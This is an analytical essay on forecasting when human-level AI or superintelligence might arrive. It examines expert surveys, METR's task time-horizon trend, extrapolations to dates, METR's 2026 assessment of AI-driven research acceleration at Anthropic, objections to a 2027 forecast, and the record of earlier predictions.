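A single answer of 100 million years raises an average so much that we can use the averages in Adamczewski's tables of raw answers to estimate how many people answered "never". For a 90% chance of FAOL, the average was about a million years, which is 1% of 100 million, so at most about 1% of the people who got this question can have answered "never". For a 90% chance of HLMI, the average was 457,000 years, so the limit is about 0.5%. For a 50% chance of HLMI, the average was only 1,310 years. A single "never" among the 850 or so people who got that question would have pushed the average above 100,000 years, so apparently nobody gave that answer.

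This is fairly direct evidence that few researchers who publish on AI think human-level AI is impossible. But it is weaker than it looks, because asking how many years something will take suggests that it will happen, and anyone who thought it impossible could have skipped the question.

The other half of the sample couldn't answer "never". They gave probabilities for fixed periods of up to 50 years for FAOL and 40 for HLMI. (The difference is a mistake that AI Impacts has carried over from earlier surveys to keep the results comparable.) The median answer for FAOL within 50 years was 10%, and at least 15% of respondents gave zero. Nobody asked them about anything later. They might have thought FAOL would arrive in 2150 or never, but the gamma curve assigns all of their remaining probability to later dates either way.

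The combined forecast for FAOL therefore has a very long tail and doesn't reach 80% until 2843. That date isn't credible as a forecast, because it depends heavily on the shape of a curve far beyond the period that half of the respondents considered.

### Why HLMI and FAOL are 69 years apart

If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI), they can presumably do every occupation too (full automation of labor, or FAOL), since occupations consist of tasks. FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI. Yet in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, the combined forecasts put FAOL more than 60 years after HLMI. AI Impacts asked different people the two questions, 1,714 for HLMI and 774 for FAOL, so no individual had to be inconsistent, but it divided them at random, so the two groups should have held similar views.

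Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. One is that only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue undisrupted. Respondents may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or they may have answered about adoption even though they were told to consider only feasibility.

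The order of the questions may also affect the answers. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents estimated when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought about the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for all jobs. The most common answers were in computing and mathematics, with 91, followed by the sciences, with 77. Computer scientists naturally see the difficulties of their own work most clearly, but AI has since made some of its fastest progress in that field.

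Because the questions are so similar, Adamczewski treats them as two wordings of one question and pools the answers, giving each equal weight. For each year, he also takes the median of respondents' probabilities, whereas Grace and colleagues took the average. The table compares his result with his recalculation using the original method, which gives 2110 for FAOL, slightly earlier than the published 2116.

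| | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, pooled by Adamczewski | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The pooled forecast has far less probability on both very early and very late dates, mostly because a median ignores how extreme the outlying answers are. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is better than the average, and only moderate confidence that pooling the questions is an improvement. If many people answered the FAOL question as if it were about adoption, pooling combines forecasts of two different things, and 2073 is not a forecast of either.

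His practical reason for pooling is that people tend to report whichever date they prefer. He looked at 20 works that cited the 2023 survey, and seven of them gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. Anyone who says that "AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" should therefore add that a random group of the same researchers gave 2116 when asked about occupations, and a sceptic who quotes 2116 should also mention 2047.

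Adamczewski would rather people didn't quote a single date. In his pooled data, a quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance of full automation by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. For 2103, the middle half of answers ranged from 25% to 100%. Respondents seemed unaware of how much they disagreed. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, 44% said "not much" and 10% said "a lot".

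### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of computer scientists, economists, technologists and other specialists every month, and puts the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) is the survey's first report. The institute asked about AGI in the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

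It defined AGI as an AI system that anyone can buy and that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. This standard is easier to meet than HLMI in that it excludes physical work and allows the machine to cost more than a person, but harder in that the system must be on sale, which HLMI does not require.

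In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year in which they would expect this if it happens. The experts' median probability was 80%. Their median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median probability was also 80%, and their median year was 2047.

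The experts' 50% probability of AGI by 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, and there is a 20% chance that it doesn't. To include that chance, we multiply each of their conditional probabilities by 80%, as with the invented forecaster Mara, which lowers the 2050 figure to 40%.

| By | If it happens before 2100 | All told |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
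| end of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The chance by 2050 is therefore about 40%. The overall median is the year when the right-hand column reaches 50%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the median is around 2057 if probability builds up evenly between those years. The same calculation puts the superforecasters' forecast at 40% by 2047.

The calculation is rough because it combines medians that may belong to different people. Suppose a panel has three members. The first gives AGI a 100% chance this century and, if it comes, a 20% chance of coming by 2050. The second gives 80% and 50%, and the third gives 30% and 90%. The median answers are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the members' own chances for 2050 are 20%, 40% and 27%, with a median of 27%. Other combinations of answers would put that median above 40%. Only the individual answers could show whether the calculation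 is too high or too low, so 2057 could easily be several years too early or too late.

The median expert assigns the remaining 20% to "not this century", which covers much more than "never". AGI might arrive in 2120. Governments might ban it, or a company might build it and use it only internally. It might cost ten times as much as a person. The panel might also fail to agree that something counts as AGI, which is quite possible given how much definitions vary. An expert who gives 20% to all of these together may give very little probability to the view that AI can't reach human level.

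The panel's other answers give some reason not to read too much into any one question. In the same wave, the institute asked how AI would rank by 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's scale of technological importance. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that AI would rank with agriculture and an 11% chance that it would rank with the rise of humans. The combined 35% is well above the roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039 that their medians imply. Part of the difference may come from comparing an average with a median. Experts may also think that AI could transform the world as much as agriculture did without meeting the institute's definition of AGI, or they may not have compared their answers.

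Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, average rankings on this ten-point scale rose modestly, by 0.20 points among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters. But in November 2026 Lifland and colleagues moved their dates much earlier, and they now give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They are a handful of specialists, not a survey, and they wrote six months after Wave 8 closed. Still, six months of news seems unlikely to explain the whole gap between their forecast and that of the panel, whose medians imply a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

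### How much the wording matters

The format of a question can change the answer by more than a decade. In 2023, respondents who were asked by what year HLMI had a given chance of arriving produced a combined 50% date of 2040. Those who were asked how likely HLMI was by a given year produced a combined 50% date of 2057. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they gave both equal weight and published a date of 2047.

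The surveys are still useful, though they are better evidence about changes in opinion than about the date itself. If the wording stays the same from one survey to the next, its effects should largely cancel out when we compare them. Researchers did move towards earlier dates, whatever the effect of the format, since even the later of the two answers, 34 years, is shorter than the 37 years that the 2022 survey found with both formats combined.

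Answers about risk can depend even more on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their estimates differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on whether the question included examples of other unlikely events and their odds. Grace and colleagues hope AI researchers, who have more training with numbers, are less easily swayed.

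The panel's organisers made a different kind of mistake in 2025, when they reported forecasts of panellists' opinions as the probabilities of events. They described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, compresses years of research into days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. They asked respondents what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. *Introducing LEAP* reported the results as the average expert seeing a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one.

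*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) argues correctly that a share of votes is not a probability. One expert might be certain that progress will be moderate but expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid, because the descriptions are vague and people see things differently. Another might think there is a 23% chance of progress so rapid that everyone votes for that scenario, and otherwise expect no votes for it. Both would answer 23%, although the first thinks rapid progress won't happen.

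The institute accepted the point and changed the report, which now gives the result as an expected share of panellists. The AGI question in Wave 8 avoids the problem because respondents were asked directly for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree. The result still depends on how panellists will judge the matter, but that seems hard to avoid when there is no generally accepted test for AGI.

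### Who answers, and what they know

About 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part in the 2023 survey. If the other 85% have different views, the results could be very inaccurate. For example, if those who answered gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) an average chance of 50% by 2047, and those who didn't would have given 30%, the average for the whole group would be 33%.

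Grace and colleagues tried to avoid a skewed sample. They described the topic only vaguely in their invitations, so that people with strong views about AI's future would be no more likely to accept. They paid participants $50, after a trial showed that payment raised the response rate. They also checked for signs that the respondents were unrepresentative and found nothing that would change the results much. The 15% response rate is normal for such a large survey, but the views of the 85% who didn't respond remain unknown.

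Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggests that the survey may have been biased towards alarm. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds to criticism of the extinction questions by noting that everyone who completed the survey answered two questions about such outcomes. There were four versions of these questions, three with a median answer of 5% and one with a median of 10%. This is a reasonable defence of the results on risk, but not of the dates, because different versions of the questions about dates produced very different answers.

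The mix of respondents also affects the dates. Those who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. Nobody knows which group is closer to the truth, but a survey with more of the first group would have reported an earlier date even if every individual forecast stayed the same.

A more basic weakness is that AI experts may not be good at predicting AI's future. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that specialists in many fields have forecast poorly, and that their respondents have no known skill at forecasting. They answer that the average of many inaccurate guesses can still be fairly accurate. That works when individual errors cancel out, but if most of the field shares a mistaken assumption, surveying more people won't correct it. The superforecasters in Wave 8 provide a partial check because they have good records on other questions. Their date for AGI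 was three years earlier than the experts'.

### "Not by current methods"

Researchers can expect AGI this century and still doubt that today's methods will produce it. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, asked about those methods in a survey for a 2025 report on the future of AI research. Of the 475 people who answered, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

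Sceptics often cite this figure, and it does count against the idea that more chips and data would be enough on their own. It isn't evidence that AI will never reach superintelligence, because a person who rejects scaling may expect new ideas to arrive. It isn't clear evidence that progress will be slow either, since the respondents weren't giving dates. "Current approaches" also meant those of early 2025, and developers have since changed their methods, partly by training models for longer on problems whose answers a computer can check. Some respondents might count this as more scaling and others as something new, so it would still be hard to say whether most of them were right.

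Answers about what worries researchers can also be mistaken for evidence about timelines. A team at University College London surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) notes that this was before reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before they answer. One open question was "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam, a member of the team, writes that the answers were very different from the usual headlines about an existential threat. But researchers can worry most about misinformation and still think that superintelligence is 15 years away. Their answers would be evidence about timelines only if they had explained that they weren't worried about superintelligence because they didn't expect it.

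Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees generally expected AI to get better at coding, then at mathematics, and eventually at developing AI, turning from an assistant into an independent developer. They disagreed about what would happen next, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at the leading companies.

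Either group could be biased. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to join a company pursuing it, and they may gain financially if others believe in it. Company employees also see new models first. Academics have less at stake in any one company, but their field tends to be cautious. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an essay by an academic AI researcher, traces this caution to the "AI winters", when the field had a bad reputation because earlier researchers had promised far more than they delivered. Academics learned to emphasise rigorous results and avoid predictions. The essay adds that some approaches have recently worked much better than one might have expected, and that so many capabilities already exist that little speculation is needed.

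Field and colleagues interviewed only 25 people, so their sample can't show how common each view is among researchers in general. Both the academics and the company researchers they interviewed accepted that AI could come to improve itself. They disagreed about when that would happen and how fast progress would then be.

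## What trend extrapolation can and cannot support

Forecasters who don't want to rely on expert opinion can measure how fast AI has been improving and extend the trend. To get a date, they have to choose what to measure, which curve to fit, and what level counts as superintelligence, and they need a reason to expect the trend to continue. Past measurements help most with choosing the curve. They don't show what level counts as superintelligence or whether the causes of past growth will last.

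### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known trend is the growth of METR's time horizon, a measure that comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
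2. Skilled professionals attempt each task as quickly as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.
3. An AI model attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.
5. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

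The curve has this form:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the time the task takes a person. α is higher for better models, and β measures how much the odds of success fall each time tasks double in length. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. Its odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:1 as tasks get about five times longer. If the same curve held for longer tasks, the model would have a 12% chance of completing a task that takes a person 167 hours, or a working month.

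The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long tasks take people. An AI usually finishes such tasks several times faster, so the horizon doesn't mean that it can work alone for two hours. It also doesn't have an even chance at every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also come from people who are new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day of a project. Someone who already knew the project would often be quicker.

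### How fast the horizon has grown

GPT-4, released in 2023, had a 50% horizon of about four minutes. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had reached about 110 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, but with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, which is more than a year of progress even at the fastest recent pace that forecasters used. The interval is so wide because METR had few very long tasks, and the model could already do most of the others. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours on this set of tasks are unreliable.

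The doubling time of AI time horizons depends on the period measured. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives seven months since 2019, possibly falling to four months in 2024. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. When 2026 models are included, the doubling time since 2024 is roughly three to four months. Only a few leading models appear each year, so one or two releases can change a short-run estimate considerably.

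The doubling time is still more reliable than the horizons. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human times. None of the variations changed the doubling time by as much as 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every model's horizon and leaves the doubling time unchanged. An error that affects long tasks more than short ones would change the doubling time. That could have happened if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possibility ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

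Successive doublings of AI's time horizon may not be equally difficult. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) compared the length of METR's 228 tasks with how hard AI found them. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially. But some of that growth was easier than it looks, and we can't assume that each doubling beyond 16 hours will be as hard as the last.

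METR has since added new tasks. On 20 November 2026, it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some of the new tasks are much longer and more open-ended, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

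### Other trends to extrapolate

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, covers more than software. It uses a statistical model to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's ability together, from all the available scores. This lets Epoch AI add harder benchmarks as AI masters the old ones, which is useful because leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, as Sarma and colleagues note.

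According to Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis, the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above the previous record. That is about four months of progress at the earlier pace. Nguyen and Fithian point out that combining so many benchmarks makes the scores harder to interpret. A time horizon of 16 hours describes a kind of task, but nobody can say what an AI with a score of 174 can do, or what a superintelligence would score.

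An older method extrapolates the inputs to AI instead of its performance. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report on "biological anchors". She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, meaning one with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Her candidate estimates came from biology and ranged from the computation a human brain performs while growing up, roughly 10²⁴ operations, to that of all nervous systems over evolution, roughly 10⁴¹. She then projected when a developer could afford each amount, given cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets. Her median was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to around 2040.

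The method at least includes a reason for the trend to continue, namely that developers can keep buying more computation. But nobody knows which anchor is right, and the lowest and highest differ by 17 orders of magnitude. Cunningham and colleagues cite rates at which compute and algorithms together improve 12- to 15-fold a year. At those rates, crossing that range would take about 15 years, but it could take many decades if growth slowed sharply.

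### From a trend to a date

METR's 80% horizon for the leading model was 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026. Reaching 167 hours, a working month, would require a horizon 54 times longer, or about 5.75 doublings. That would take 40 months at the pace since 2019, which is one doubling every seven months. It would take 23 months if the horizon doubled every four months, and 17 months if it doubled every three, the fast end of the newest estimates.

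The table repeats the calculation for other goals, counting a working week as 40 hours and a working year as 2,000.

| Goal for the 80% horizon | Doublings from May 2026 | Every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working week | 3.7 | April 2027 | August 2027 | July 2028 |
| One working month | 5.75 | October 2027 | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| One working year | 9.3 | September 2028 | June 2029 | October 2031 |
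| Three working years | 10.9 | February 2029 | January 2030 | September 2032 |

The projected date also depends on the success rate chosen. If the 50% horizon in May 2026 was 16 hours, the most that METR's tasks could reliably measure, a month-long horizon at 50% was 3.4 doublings away. At four months per doubling, it would arrive in mid-2027, about nine months earlier than at 80%.

These dates also assume that every doubling takes equally long. If the next one takes four months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before, the year-long horizon arrives in 25 months instead of 37. If each doubling takes 10% longer than the one before, it arrives in 57 months. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (whose doublings keep getting shorter), but a change of 10% per doubling would be harder to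 detect than either of those.

Forecasters disagree about what time horizon would indicate a given capability, and sometimes change their own answer. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, used to extrapolate METR's trend to predict an "automated coder", an AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removed 1.6 doublings, or just over six months at the four-month doubling time he was using. This was part of why his median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it was unclear whether any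 finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and they turned to other measures.

METR's curve doesn't imply that an AI with a month-long horizon is superintelligent. Many ordinary professionals complete month-long software projects, and this AI would fail at one in five of them. The scale also can't easily measure abilities far beyond those of humans. METR defines a task's length by how long people take to complete it, so a task that nobody can complete has no length. The people it times are skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, not the best in the world.

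Long task horizons could still bring superintelligence closer by speeding up AI research. This is a reason to extrapolate from the speed of AI research instead.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

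The main public evidence of acceleration is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

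METR guesses that AI assistance causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year. But outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR writes that it "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

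If AI has doubled the overall pace of AI progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) estimates this speed-up in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capabilities improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve about 2.5 to 3 times faster to double the overall pace, or exactly 3 times faster if the two normally contribute equally. Improving algorithms takes compute for experiments as well as researchers' labour. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling its pace requires a ninefold speed-up in labour.

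Cotra allows for uncertainty at each step and gets a range of about four to nine. She then raises the estimate to around ten, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff reported about 12 in informal polls. Cotra writes that a "naive extrapolation" of compounding acceleration would give superintelligence within a year.

### The 2027 forecast

Lifland and colleagues based their November forecasts largely on METR's assessment. The forecasts cover the superhuman AI researcher, which could replace a company's human researchers, and "top-expert-dominating AI", their name for AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks. The latter comes close to superintelligence, although a system could qualify by beating the experts by a small margin.

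They estimate that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This fits METR's figures, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. They then extrapolated in several ways.

| What they extrapolated | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
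|---|---|
| AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| The speed-up from each extra point on the Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Their earlier model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 (median) |

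The methods behind these dates share much of their evidence, so their agreement provides less support than it would if they were independent. If METR has overestimated the acceleration, several of the dates are too early. The forecasters also weighed evidence beyond these dates before settling on 2027 as the likely year for a superhuman AI researcher, and on a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028.

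### Tadepalli's objections

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but became less comfortable with them. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that METR's assessment is only about automating AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time often accept that AI will automate this research. They doubt that a superhuman AI researcher would soon lead to AI that beats experts at everything else, because such AI would still need data from other fields that may be slow to collect. METR's assessment contains no evidence about that step, so it gives these people no reason to change their minds about it.

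Lifland and colleagues' model treats the step as more AI research, which a superhuman researcher would speed up. Patel's argument that AI methods tend to work across many tasks gives that assumption some support, but nothing METR measured at Anthropic does. Tadepalli finds a bottleneck in hard-to-score work plausible, though he says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a firm position.

He also thinks METR may have given AI too much credit for the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause, but not faster growth in compute for experiments. Anthropic has good reason to provide more of it, because more productive researchers can use more experiments. In Cotra's simple model, if researchers had twice as much compute for experiments as the calculation assumes, the labour speed-up needed to triple algorithmic progress would fall from 9x to 4.5x.

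Tadepalli takes another estimate from a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. If compute for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times faster with no extra help from AI. He expects this to matter roughly as much as AI assistance.

He also doubts the staff's reports that AI makes them 12 times faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold "serial labor acceleration" as a benefit equal to employees doing everything four times faster, including meetings and thinking. By Tadepalli's calculation, a company with a sevenfold acceleration would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues to avoid going back from the best models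 to the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an acceleration of only about 1.3 times, which would make overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

That probably understates AI's contribution, as he acknowledges. The question compared new AI with older AI, so it left out whatever GPT-5.2 was already contributing, and the answers came from a different company. Still, multiplying 1.24 by 1.12 gives about 1.4, which is METR's estimate of the acceleration when it includes all developers' models. Modest help from AI and plenty of extra compute could account for all of the acceleration if that estimate is right, but not if the true figure is 1.9.

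Tadepalli also sees a reason for doubt in Google DeepMind's recent progress. The company caught up with the leading public models in 2026, although its reported level of research automation looks closer to OpenAI's than to what METR described at Anthropic. If AI assistance now mattered more than anything else, one might expect the companies with the best internal models to widen their lead. This is weaker evidence, since companies don't release all their models, and Tadepalli grants that DeepMind may still be behind internally.

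Lifland and colleagues' forecast partly answers the objection about compute. Their extrapolation of research taste assumes only that the recent pace of progress continues, whatever is causing it, and still gives 2027. But the cause affects whether the pace can continue. A company can't increase its compute for experiments at twice the usual rate indefinitely, because it would eventually run out of chips or have to take them from training and customers. The answer also doesn't address the step from AI research to everything else.

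### Benchmarks and real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which much real work lacks. METR found that AI's performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. It also expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. If AI's horizon in a field is 1,000 times shorter than in software, and both double every four months, that field is about ten doublings, or 40 months, behind.

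The November 2026 update included tasks that require judgment, and AI did worse on them. Newsroom America reports that models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so the failure to design useful ones is some evidence against forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher as well as forecasts of superintelligence.

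*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data OpenAI and Google published on their own internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons on real work also doubled every four months, they would be about 20 months behind. Naam argues that the gap is growing, in which case the delay would grow too. But part of the gap may come from the extrapolation, because Naam estimated the METR horizons from scores on the Capabilities Index.

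High scores on that index don't guarantee good work either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

All this makes dates from METR's curve too early for most kinds of work, unless something else speeds progress up, but it doesn't show that AI has stopped improving at real work. METR found similar exponential trends at different levels in other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, although much of that data was less reliable. A sceptic who relies on the gap between benchmarks and work should therefore say how fast AI is improving at work. If its time horizon there is short but doubles every seven months, the gap supports later dates, and it would support "never" only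 if that horizon stopped growing.

### What evidence a predicted flattening would need

Exponential growth always ends, and an S-shaped curve looks almost exactly like an exponential at first. Suppose the time horizon follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve that levels off at 1,000 hours, or six working months. At 16 hours, it would be growing only 1.6% more slowly than an exponential, so a doubling that used to take four months would take about two days longer. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis changed the doubling time by more than that by treating the human times differently, so nobody could detect the slowdown.

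One reason METR gives for not fitting S-shaped curves is that small changes in the data would produce very different ceilings. METR has also seen no sign of a slowdown. But the same sensitivity makes a steady trend so far poor evidence against a ceiling at 1,000 hours, though it gives no reason to expect one there.

The general point that exponentials end therefore does little to help predict dates. Someone could have made the same point in 2023, when GPT-4's horizon was four minutes, but the horizon has since doubled more than seven times. Forecasts that extend a trend have been wrong in both directions. Todd's figures for the end of 2026 were too low, while Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was slower than their scenario had predicted.

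A forecaster who predicts that progress will flatten at a particular time needs evidence about what would cause it to. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes it as plausible that progress will slow or plateau by 2030, for example because of shortages of data or energy, but also that it will continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research. A sceptic who expects a shortage of electricity would have to estimate how much will be available, how much progress depends on it, and how much of the shortage better algorithms could offset. Clearly longer doubling times across several successive models would also be good evidence, especially if the slowdown appeared on more than one measure.

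Claude Mythos Preview made an unusually large jump on the Capabilities Index in 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may have used more compute for this model than its usual trend would predict. If so, progress might slow again once compute returned to trend. This is a good example of a specific prediction because it includes both a cause and an expected result. Claude Fable 5.2 was still ahead of the earlier trend in November, which counts against a quick return to the old pace, though Anthropic's compute may also have stayed above trend.

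People who expect the trend to continue need evidence about causes as well. Training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year. If the time horizon depends on that growth, extending the curve from 2026 to 2029 assumes that developers will train models with 64 to 125 times as much compute, or that better algorithms will make up for any shortfall. Extending it to 2032 assumes at least another 64-fold increase.

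## How earlier forecasts turned out

People have been predicting human-level AI for more than 60 years, and many of the predicted dates have passed. The best-known early predictions were far too optimistic. In recent years, most forecasters have instead underestimated what AI would be able to do.

### Predictions before 2012

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. This is roughly what survey researchers now call full automation of labor (FAOL). It still hasn't happened, so his 1985 deadline was off by at least four decades.

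Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. They also reported that experts' predictions contradicted each other and were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier predictions that had failed.

Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to how they had built and interpreted a spreadsheet, and they agreed. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the main clue was that the study's public dataset doesn't divide people into experts and non-experts. The study therefore gives no good reason to think that experts know as little as everyone else.

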